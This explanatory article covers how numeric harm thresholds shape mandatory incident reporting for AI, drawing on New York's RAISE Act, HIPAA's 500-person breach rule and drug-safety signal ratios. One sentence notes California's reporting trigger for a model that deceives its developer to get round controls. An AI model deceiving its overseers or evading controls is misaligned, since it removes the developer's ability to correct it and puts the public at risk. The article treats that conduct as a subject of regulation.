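# Numeric Harm Thresholds for Mandatory AI Incident Disclosure

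## What a numeric harm threshold does

Many laws require companies to report accidents, injuries, data breaches or malfunctions to a public authority, but almost none requires a report of everything that goes wrong. A common way to limit the duty to report is a harm threshold, the amount of harm (in people, money, hours or records) at which the duty begins. US rules on health data use 500 people. Recent American laws on the most powerful AI models use more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one part of their definition of a reportable event. Companies use the number to work out whether they have to report an event, to whom, and how fast.

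AI statutes usually also contain coverage thresholds, which use size to determine which companies and models the law applies to. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has both kinds of threshold. According to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a summary from the small news site Bot Mutiny, the Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer counts as "large" if its revenue passed $500 million in the preceding year. Neither figure measures harm, and confusing them with the fifty-person figure leads to mistakes about who has which duties. The revenue test determines which developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, but every developer of a covered model must report critical safety incidents (the Act's term for reportable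 events), whatever its revenue. If all of a company's models stay below 10^26 operations, even one that injures a thousand people does not trigger a report to New York under the Act.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to the New York law, raises concerns about that gap. It cites a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No harm threshold would make such a case reportable, because the coverage threshold already excludes it.

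Reporting an incident to a regulator also does not necessarily inform the public or the victims. New York gives developers 72 hours to report to the state, and Bot Mutiny notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. People injured in a reportable incident might never learn from the state that a report exists. Some laws, including those on health data, separately require notice to victims or the press.

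### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is any condition that starts a duty to report, whether or not it includes a number. Suppose a country requires the operator of a medical chatbot to notify the health ministry within 72 hours of learning that a single incident, to which the chatbot materially contributed, injured more than fifty people within thirty days. The amount, more than fifty, is the easiest part of this trigger to read, but its meaning depends on six other parts.

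One thing a threshold rule must define is the kind of harm, because undefined harm can't be counted. The invented rule covers injury, but it is unclear whether a patient in severe distress has an injury. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against a set of criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Psychological distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity did not fit the descriptions on their severity scale, although regulators had clearly treated those incidents as severe.

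Whether an event reaches the threshold also depends on what the law treats as one incident. If the same faulty dosing advice injures three people at each of forty hospitals, the operator has either one incident with 120 injured or forty incidents with three injured each, and only the first count leads to a report. A rule that counts events with a common cause together would settle the question, but AI law has mostly not settled it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved both when a single AI incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The choice can change totals greatly. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press coverage, held 2,813 reports that its editors had linked to 547 incidents.

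The time window matters most when harm accumulates slowly. Ten injuries a month for six months add up to sixty, but any thirty-day window contains at most about ten of them.

A threshold can require a strict or loose causal link between the AI system and the harm. "Materially contributed" is a looser standard than "caused", and the EU AI Act's standard is looser still, because it includes harm to which a system "directly or indirectly" leads. A common legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could answer this for a single interaction when the harm was psychological or came from mass-produced fake images.

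The remaining two parts are the moment of awareness and the person who counts. In the invented rule, the clock starts when the operator learns that the total has passed fifty, so an operator that counts slowly can report late without breaking the law. The operator may also be badly placed to count, because it can see the dangerous advice in its logs but the hospitals see the patients. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, meaning that developers hold most of the evidence about the triggering event and have the least reason to report it, while those who could assess the harm cannot see the event. If a threshold requires both pieces of information, the official count may stay below it long after the fifty-first injury.

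### Counts, rates and other measures

Counts are simple to state, but they don't account for scale. Fifty-one injuries among a thousand users suggest a disaster, but among a hundred million users they might be no more than the background rate. A rate trigger divides harm by use and requires a report when the result exceeds its baseline by more than an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues favour this design for continuous harms with no clear start. They take it from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed it. The design needs more than a count does: agreed categories of harm, continuous data and enough recorded events to establish what is normal. AI developers currently publish occasional snapshots, each with its own categories.

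Money and duration are convenient measures because companies already record them in their accounts and server logs. The criteria in the EU's rules for financial firms include a loss above €100,000 and a disruption longer than 24 hours. A monetary trigger is better suited to harms like a wiped database than to harms like humiliation, which may never result in a bill.

Some triggers require only one event. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for cases to add up would use up the time in which a report is useful. A pre-harm trigger requires no victim. California's frontier AI law has one that applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for cases where there is little time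 to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting injuries. These conditions are sensible, since a duty to report everything that might have gone wrong would have no natural limit.

### Where to set the number

Lowering the threshold brings in incidents that would otherwise go unreported, but it can give the regulator more reports than it can handle. The chatbot rule shows how steep this tradeoff can be. Suppose 10,000 incidents a year each harm at least one person, and the harm per incident follows a Pareto distribution, in which most events are small and a few are enormous. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.2, incidents that harm more than *x* people make up *x*^−1.2 of all incidents and account for *x*^−0.2 of the total harm.

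| Threshold (people harmed) | Reports a year | Share of incidents | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| More than 10 | 631 | 6.3% | 63% |
| More than 50 | 91 | 0.9% | 46% |
| More than 500 | 6 | 0.06% | 29% |

A threshold of 50 therefore covers less than 1% of incidents but nearly half of all the harm. If the ministry has staff to investigate 200 cases a year, it could lower the threshold to about 26. Reports would more than double, but the share of harm they cover would rise only from 46% to 52%, so on these figures a high threshold looks efficient.

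The shares of incidents and harm above the threshold depend on the exponent, which is illustrative here and not drawn from records of AI incidents. With an exponent of 2, large events are much rarer, and the same threshold of 50 captures 0.04% of incidents and 2% of the harm. Few AI incidents have been recorded so far, so there is little data for estimating the true exponent. The calculation also assumes that companies count everyone they harm and do not split one course of events into several incidents, and that all injured people count equally. The percentages are long-run averages. With an exponent of 1.2, the variance is infinite, and the share of harm above the threshold in any given year may depend mostly on whether that year's largest incident was very large.

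A more serious objection is that, if reporting is meant to prevent harm, the threshold should not be chosen to capture as much past harm as possible. The 9,909 incidents below the line may include the first signs of a fault that later injures thousands. The curve also starts at one injured person, so it leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, which can make up most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate from elsewhere in medicine that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. How much warning near misses give depends on whether small and large events share causes. If they do, a regulator that receives reports only of disasters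 will miss the chance to detect those causes earlier.

### Mandatory reports beside voluntary ones

Older industries mostly don't use one threshold for both purposes. Wei and Heim compared nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In these industries, legal mandates generally apply to severe harm that has already happened, and the reports usually go to a regulator that can impose penalties. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Wei and Heim conclude that mandates alone may provide too little information about safety, because severe events are rare and people not covered by any mandate hold much of the useful information.

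Some evidence suggests that mandates change behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The same study shows that the wording of a trigger can matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the intruder took the encryption key along with the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

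Voluntary channels have a more uneven record. The best-known one, for American aviation, has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes the names, and cannot fine anyone. When the railways copied the design, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation, since AI developers compete hard, share little technical information and have almost no unionised workers, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. If they are right, AI will have to rely more on mandatory triggers than aviation does. The comparison does not help in choosing the threshold number. Wei and Heim say only that a threshold should bring in most new hazards without producing more reports than the system can handle, and they consider how best to define a reportable AI incident an open question.

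An earlier proposal would make disclosure depend less on the numeric threshold. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each fails alone. Mandates apply only within the law's jurisdiction. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Citizen databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers and press coverage. The paper also calls for an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

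Under such a system, the ministry in the chatbot example could keep its threshold at fifty and still hear from a single injured patient or a worried nurse. The risk is that reporting channels become too numerous and confusing. Wei and Heim report that American cybersecurity already has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. To address this, Dixon and Frase propose a central authority that would set minimum contents for every report, with agencies adapting these requirements to their own fields.

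### How few places require AI incident reports

For AI, the more basic difficulty is that most countries have no reporting duty to which a threshold could apply. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China's rule covers illegal content and includes no measure of harm. New York and Illinois have since adopted mandates too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The US federal government is still working out its own arrangements. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. The guidance that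 federal agencies published that month is voluntary.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count outside the United States and China. It covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. Ten of the twenty have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Two of those ten, France and Germany, apply EU law, which leaves eight with no such duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

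South Korea shows how much such counts depend on definitions. It was one of Wei and Heim's four, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel for serious incidents in its AI act or the act's implementing decree. The only Korean provision they found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which firms should immediately report when an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public evidence from 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in only about a quarter of them.

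Existing provisions are often incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty is unenforceable unless it has an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions they found, which include soft law and unpassed bills, 19 state no consequence and only six set a defined period, the shortest being six hours in India's cybersecurity guidelines. Just three combine a period with a consequence. Two of those are EU law and the other covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. No instrument outside the EU ties a defined level of severity to a deadline, and none in the sample imposes a binding duty to report near misses.

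Each of the 27 also has a single party report on what it controls. If five companies' chatbots gave the same bad advice and each company's chatbots injured twenty people, no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for adding up the five totals.

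## Health data breaches: the 500-person line

The United States has had a harm threshold for health data since 2009. Its health department, HHS, collects reports of breaches both above and below the threshold, so official figures exist for both. The rule is part of the regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process claims. Their contractors, which the law calls business associates, must tell the client whose data they exposed.

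### What counts as a breach

The current rule is *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. It defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. It makes three exceptions. The first is for staff who open the wrong file in good faith, and the second is for accidental disclosures between two people at the same organisation who are both allowed to see such information. The third is for disclosures to someone who could not have retained the information, as when a nurse hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back unread. The rule does not cover data that the organisation encrypted to the department's standard.

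Any other impermissible use or disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" that the information was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. If a hospital recovers a stolen laptop and a forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files, it may not have to notify anyone. The hospital bears the burden of proof and must document its reasoning.

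Under the interim rule of 2009, an incident was a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the person affected. HHS removed that standard in *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (Federal Register, 2013) because it judged "harm to an individual" too subjective and expected organisations to interpret it inconsistently. About 60 of the roughly 70 public comments on the question had supported the harm standard. HHS also decided against requiring notice of every impermissible disclosure, which it considered too costly and likely to leave patients anxious or eventually indifferent.

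This leaves the first decision to the organisation that has to report. *To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches*, a study of hospital and other privacy officers, found a grey area in which officers make different decisions, and that education, credentials and experience affect the decision to report. Two clinics that send the same fax to the wrong address may therefore disagree about whether a breach occurred, even before they count the patients affected.

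### What changes at 500

After a breach, the organisation must notify every affected person, even if there is only one. Some commenters asked HHS to waive individual letters for breaches affecting more than 250,000 or 500,000 people because postage would cost so much, but HHS refused. The 500-person threshold determines who else must be notified, and when.

| People affected | Notice to each person | Notice to HHS | Notice to the press |
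|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 499 | Within 60 days of discovery | Yearly, within 60 days of the end of the year | None |
| Exactly 500 | Within 60 days of discovery | At the same time as the letters; HHS lists the breach publicly | None |
| 501 or more | Within 60 days of discovery | At the same time as the letters; HHS lists the breach publicly | Only if more than 500 live in one state or smaller jurisdiction |

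The 60 days are an outer limit, and the rule also forbids unreasonable delay. Congress required organisations to report the larger breaches to HHS "immediately". HHS interpreted this to mean at the same time as the letters, partly so that organisations could investigate first and avoid reporting wrong information.

The two 500-person tests are based on different counts. The test for notifying HHS uses the total number of people affected, wherever they live, while the test for notifying the press uses the number in each state. In the Federal Register notice's example, a breach affects 200 people each in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The organisation must report it promptly to HHS but need not tell the press.

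When a contractor causes a breach, the rule counts the affected people separately for each of its clients. In another of the department's examples, a contractor exposes the records of 800 people in one state, 450 of them patients of one client and 350 of another. Neither client has to notify the press, because neither has more than 500 affected patients. The duty to notify HHS also falls on each client, so by the same reasoning both could leave their part of the breach for the yearly log.

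HHS's public list of breaches includes 31 hospitals, most of them rehabilitation hospitals, that each reported a hacked network server with a contractor involved on 29 March 2024. Their entries add up to about 99,000 people, and the smallest covers 848. The list does not show whether a single intrusion caused all of them. If one did, a hospital with 400 patients exposed in the same intrusion would not have appeared on the list.

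### What the line captures

The latest official totals are for 2024, from HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*.

| Breaches in 2024 | Fewer than 500 people | 500 people or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 74,299 | 663 |
| People affected | 340,618 | 242,908,056 |
| Average per breach | 4.6 | 366,000 |
| Hacking and IT incidents | 885 | 534 |
| Investigations opened | 2 | 663 |

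Fewer than 1% of the reported breaches account for 99.9% of the people affected (counting anyone caught in two breaches twice). The attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare alone affected about 192 million people, but the share is still above 99% without it. This pattern is far more concentrated than the one in the invented chatbot example. A threshold of 500 works extremely well if the aim is to cover as many affected people as possible with few reports.

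The 500-person line works less well as a way of finding weaknesses early. Most entries in the small-breach log are minor accidents or misconduct, such as test results sent to the wrong patient or employees who looked up relatives' files, and 60% involve paper records. But the log also contains 885 hacking incidents, compared with 534 on the public list. A small practice may have the same insecure software as a large hospital chain, and HHS might not hear of an attack on the practice until fourteen months after its discovery. HHS then investigates almost none of these reports. The breach rule doesn't make 500 people the threshold for an investigation, but in 2024 that number came very close to being the threshold in practice.

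The headcount also leaves out harm to patient care. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) identified 374 attacks on US healthcare organisations from 2016 to 2021. It found evidence that 166 disrupted care and that 16 led hospitals to divert ambulances. A clinic that closes for two weeks but loses few records can stay below the 500-person line. Neprash and colleagues suggest that policymakers could add disruption to the required reports. EU finance rules similarly count hours of outage alongside other criteria.

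### Change Healthcare's count

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, the company filed its breach report on 19 July and gave the "approximate number of individuals affected" as 500, the minimum for the public list. By 22 October it had sent about 100 million notices. It put the number affected at about 190 million in January 2025 and at about 192.7 million on 31 July, roughly 385,000 times the number in its first filing. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that 192.7 million was the final total (*Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*).

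An organisation that doesn't yet know how many people a breach affected can still file with HHS, but it should give an estimate and update it later. To tell whether the trigger applies, it only needs to know whether the total has reached 500, which it can often establish long before it has an exact count. The deadline runs from when the organisation discovers the breach, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so slow counting does not postpone it as it could under the chatbot rule.

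The system was still slow for the people whose data Change held. Hospitals and insurers were legally responsible for notifying their own patients, but many depended on Change to tell them whose records the attackers had reached. HHS said the 60-day period for these organisations would not start until they had received the information they needed from Change or its parent.

A regulator also cannot use a placeholder to decide which breaches to look at first. HHS didn't need the number in this case, because the attack had disrupted healthcare across the country and HHS had opened an investigation in March, four months before the filing. But a less conspicuous breach of ten million records could be listed as 500 and look the same as one that really did affect 500 people. Later corrections can also obscure what was first reported. A subsequent copy of the HHS list shows 100,000,000 people beside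 Change's original filing date of 19 July 2024, and that entry doesn't show the first number.

### Filings at 500 and just below it

Change was one of many organisations to use a placeholder. In *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, a blog post for the healthcare compliance company Bluesight, Vanwyk (2024) counted 49 entries of exactly 500 among the 488 reports for 2024 listed by 12 September. That cluster is striking because most listed breaches are much larger. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) found a median of 3,790 people among 6,612 listed breaches from October 2009 to December 2025. Some breaches may have affected exactly 500 people, but Vanwyk thinks most of the round numbers are placeholders.

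Many organisations do not replace their placeholder figures of 500 or 501. At the end of 2023, 53 reports from that year still had one, and 38 of those remained unchanged the following September. Another 36 entries from 2019 to 2022 still stood at 500. The news site DataBreaches.net asked HHS how it follows up on such filings and then filed a freedom of information request, but had received no substantive answer by the time Vanwyk wrote. Harm totals taken from the list will therefore be too low by an unknown amount.

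Clustering just below 500 would be more worrying, because it could mean that organisations understate their counts to stay off the list. No published study seems to have tested for it. HHS could check, because it holds the individual reports, but it does not publish the smaller breaches individually. This also limited *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, a study of breaches from 2012 to 2016. The yearly totals are too coarse to show whether there is clustering. With 74,299 small breaches and 340,618 people affected, as many as 534 breaches could have involved exactly 499 people if every other breach involved only one.

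Organisations have a plausible motive to keep a reported breach under 500 patients, since one with 499 avoids the public list and almost certainly an investigation. But the organisation still has to write to all 499 patients, any of whom might complain, and HHS can ask to see its records. Evidence of deliberate splitting to stay under a threshold has to come from other fields, such as cash deposits.

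There is better evidence that some incidents never appear in the public record. Of the 374 ransomware attacks that Neprash and colleagues found, 84 were not in the public HHS database. Some may have affected fewer than 500 people. In other cases, the organisation may have concluded that there was a low probability of compromise, or been unsure whether it had to report an attack that encrypted data without removing it. Public data are not enough to tell which explanation applies, so the 84 missing attacks do not show that 84 organisations broke the law. Of the other 290 attacks, 203 appeared in the database more than 60 days after the attack.

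### Other numbers, and a law without one

American states set their own thresholds for reporting breaches of personal data to the state attorney general. According to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), as of June 2023 California required a report when a breach affected more than 500 residents. The threshold was 500 in Delaware, Iowa and Washington and 1,000 in Hawaii, while Maine and Indiana had no minimum. A company that exposed the data of 400 people in each of these seven states, 2,800 in total, would have had to report only to the attorneys general of Maine and Indiana.

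The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no numeric threshold for reporting. Article 33, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. One leaked psychiatric file can therefore be reportable, while the loss of a million properly encrypted records may not be. This test accounts for severity, which a headcount cannot, but it relies on the kind of judgement that HHS found too subjective in 2013. It can also bring in many reports. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) lists 9,500 notifications for Ireland, a country of about five million people, although the GDPR covers every sector and HIPAA covers only healthcare.

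### Why records are easier to count than injuries

HIPAA can use a simple number partly because it counts the people whose records an organisation exposed, whether or not they were later harmed. Nobody has to establish whether a later identity theft came from this breach or another. A hospital already has a database with each patient's name and usually an address, which it needs anyway to notify them by letter. Exposure also happens at the time of the breach, whereas an injury may take months to appear and a doctor may never connect it to its cause.

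This simple count treats unequal harms alike. A leaked appointment date and a leaked HIV diagnosis each add one person to the total. The organisation considers how sensitive the data is when it assesses whether there was a breach, but not when it compares the number of people affected with 500.

Even this relatively easy count took Change about seventeen months from the attack. Counting injuries from a chatbot's dosing advice would be harder still for an operator that never sees the patients. The closest equivalent to HIPAA's measure would be the number of users who received the faulty advice, which the operator could estimate from its logs within days. Many of those users would have ignored the advice or come to no harm, so an exposure threshold would have to be much higher than an injury threshold to produce the same number of reports.

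## Medicines: single serious cases and statistical signals

Under drug law in the United States and the EU, one suspected case is enough to oblige a company to report, because the only evidence that a medicine caused an injury may be a doctor's or patient's suspicion. After a data breach, by comparison, a hospital can list the patients whose records leaked. Analysts apply numerical thresholds to drug reports later, when they search the pooled reports for reactions that appear with one drug more often than with others.

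The duty exists because trials before approval are too small to detect all rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of producing at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 100 cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rewrote its reporting rules in 1985, and its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* described the system's main purpose as early warning of serious safety problems, especially with new drugs.

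### One serious case

The current US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR, 21 CFR 314.80), defines a reaction as "serious" if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital admission or longer stay, a persistent or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other events can qualify if a doctor judges that they endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The rule includes convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay as one example.

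A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. The label must match the case in severity and detail, so if it mentions only hepatitis, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is still unexpected.

A company must report each case that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must then investigate and send anything new within another 15 days. Other cases go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that.

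The EU's reporting duties come from Article 107 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended. They depend on whether the suspected reaction is serious, not on whether it is unexpected.

| Suspected reaction | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, not on the label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, already on the label | Next quarterly or annual report | 15 days |
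| Not serious | Next quarterly or annual report | 90 days |

The 15-day reporting duties also cover reactions abroad, while those with longer deadlines mostly cover domestic reactions. The EU has just replaced its medicines legislation. The new laws enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but the law firm Sidley expected a 24-month transition for many provisions in its *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

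In the United States, how quickly a company must report a reaction depends on what it has already disclosed. The company must report the first death from liver failure within 15 days. Once the label lists fatal liver failure, the company can leave the fiftieth such death for the annual report, which may arrive up to fourteen months later. This reserves urgent reports for new problems, but a known reaction could become more common without prompting one. The FDA once tried to catch such increases with a reporting trigger based on rates.

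The EU's broader duty produces many reports. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines that year, about three quarters of them serious. The full set covered about 1.13 million individual cases, because some reports were follow-ups on the same patient. Drug safety cases are counted by patient, so an analyst who compared the raw number of reports with a threshold would overstate the number of cases by more than half. EU law also requires companies to help find duplicates, since a patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction.

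### Suspicion without proof

Neither system requires a company to prove that its drug caused the harm. The US definition covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and failures of the drug to work. The EU directive covers "suspected" reactions. If proof were required, a company could judge each of its first few cases unconvincing on its own, even when together they would have shown a pattern.

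Under the US rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the reaction, and the company may deny that it did. A company that fails to report or keep records can lose its approval to sell the drug.

For a case from a study of a marketed drug, a company must send an urgent report only if it concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug was responsible. Cases that doctors report on their own don't have to meet this test. One reason may be that study staff record every illness among participants, while a doctor who writes to a drug company has usually suspected a connection already.

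The 15-day limit was a compromise. FDA had proposed 30 working days for almost all reactions, and critics objected that staff would spend their time on trivial, known ones. Others wanted fatal reactions reported within a day or a week. FDA rejected shorter deadlines because they would bring in more incomplete reports and slow its decisions. FDA, which was then receiving almost 40,000 reports a year, settled on 15 working days for the most important ones.

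### From a pile of reports to a ratio

A regulator that receives over a million reports a year can't rely on staff to notice every pattern. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* recommends summary statistics when a database grows too fast for people to examine each report. One such statistic is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed and tested it on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

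The calculation starts by sorting all reports into four groups.

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

If the drug has no special connection with the event, the event should make up about the same proportion of its reports as of everyone else's. The ratio of the two proportions is

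PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12 / 400) ÷ (500 / 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6.

At the rate of the other drugs, 400 reports would include two that name the event. This drug has twelve.

Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four observed numbers are from those expected if drug and event were unrelated. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the observed and expected numbers in each cell, dividing by the expected number, and adding the results for all four cells. If drug and event are unrelated, a value of at least 4 occurs by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. In the example, the expected number in the first cell is 2.04 and chi-squared is about 49, so the drug passes all three tests.

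The criteria exclude different things, as these invented variations show. In each row, 500 of the 100,000 reports for the other drugs are still reports of the event.

| Reports of the event | All reports for the drug | PRR | Chi-squared | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | 6 | 49 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 16 | No, too few cases |
| 3 | 240 | 2.5 | 2.7 | No, chance is a plausible explanation |
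| 300 | 40,000 | 1.5 | 31 | No, the ratio is below 2 |

The last row is the most troubling because the drug produces no signal despite having 100 more reports of the event than expected. At the rate of the other drugs, its 40,000 reports would include 200 of the event. The drug in the first row produces a signal with only ten more than expected. A minimum ratio of 2 can therefore detect harm concentrated in one drug's reports while missing a larger amount of harm spread across the many users of a popular drug.

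Other criteria avoid this. In a retrospective test on its own database, EMA required three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The interval in the last row runs from about 1.3 to 1.7, so the popular drug would produce a signal under that rule. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which add up quickly when analysts screen thousands of combinations of drug and event.

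Even the stricter criteria produce many signals that need no action. Evans and colleagues applied theirs to the 15 newly marketed UK drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating, and the other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation.

In Europe, people then narrow down the statistical results. In 2025 analysts produced 14,555 statistical outputs on 2,799 substances. For medicines with EU-wide approval, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, including some from other sources such as medical journals. The EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, covering both these medicines and nationally approved ones. It recommended changes to the product information in 26 cases and considered routine monitoring sufficient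 in 12. One led to a formal review of the medicine, and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

The numerical criteria here help analysts decide what to examine. They do not determine whether a company must disclose anything, because it has already submitted the individual cases. A slightly wrong threshold therefore does less damage than it would in a disclosure law, because the reports stay in the database and an analyst can run a different test on them the next month.

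It also matters that the regulator pools the reports. From February 2018 to the end of 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies monitored the European database for signals about selected substances. Companies sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid, and only one led to a confirmed signal. The EU has since dropped the requirement for these separate notifications. Companies can also raise concerns in their periodic safety reports, so the figures don't cover all of their detection work. Still, the figures give little support for relying on companies alone to find patterns.

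### Why a signal is not a risk estimate

Both proportions in a PRR are calculated from reports, not patients, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that the drug makes the event six times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether the twelve cases came from 1,000 users or ten million. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected value comes from the other drugs and events in the database.

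The ratio can therefore change even when the harm stays the same. Suppose the drug in the example also causes nausea, and patients send in 800 reports of it. The same twelve cases now make up 1% of the drug's 1,200 reports, and the PRR falls from 6 to 2. A few more nausea reports would push the PRR below the threshold.

Publicity can raise a drug's PRR even when nobody new has been harmed. Suppose a drug has 2 reports of an event out of 400 and a PRR of 1. A television programme then suggests a link, and ten patients report events that happened some time ago. The drug now has 12 reports out of 410 and a PRR of 5.9. The ratio alone cannot distinguish a newly noticed harm from a newly publicised one, but an analyst can check whether the reports arrived after the broadcast and the events happened before it.

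Most adverse drug reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which compared the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with those that reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. In general practice, serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported than reactions overall, with a median of 80% unreported in the five studies that compared the two. In hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was still 95%.

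This spread in under-reporting rates makes it hard to estimate the number of injuries from the number of reports. Twelve reports would imply about 67 cases if 82% go unreported, 200 if 94% do, and 600 if 98% do.

In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems. The article updates their 2009 review, which found a strong relationship between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If knowledge and attitudes are the cause, a legal duty on companies can only partly solve the problem, because a company cannot pass on a case that no doctor or patient mentioned to it.

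Under-reporting distorts a fixed count much more than a ratio. If people report 6% of the reactions to each drug, the proportions in the four-cell table hardly change and the PRR stays near 6. But a trigger of more than fifty reported injuries would take about 850 actual injuries to reach. The ratio is reliable only if people are about equally willing to report the event whichever drug is involved, and publicity about one drug breaks that condition.

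### Duties that start when a rate rises

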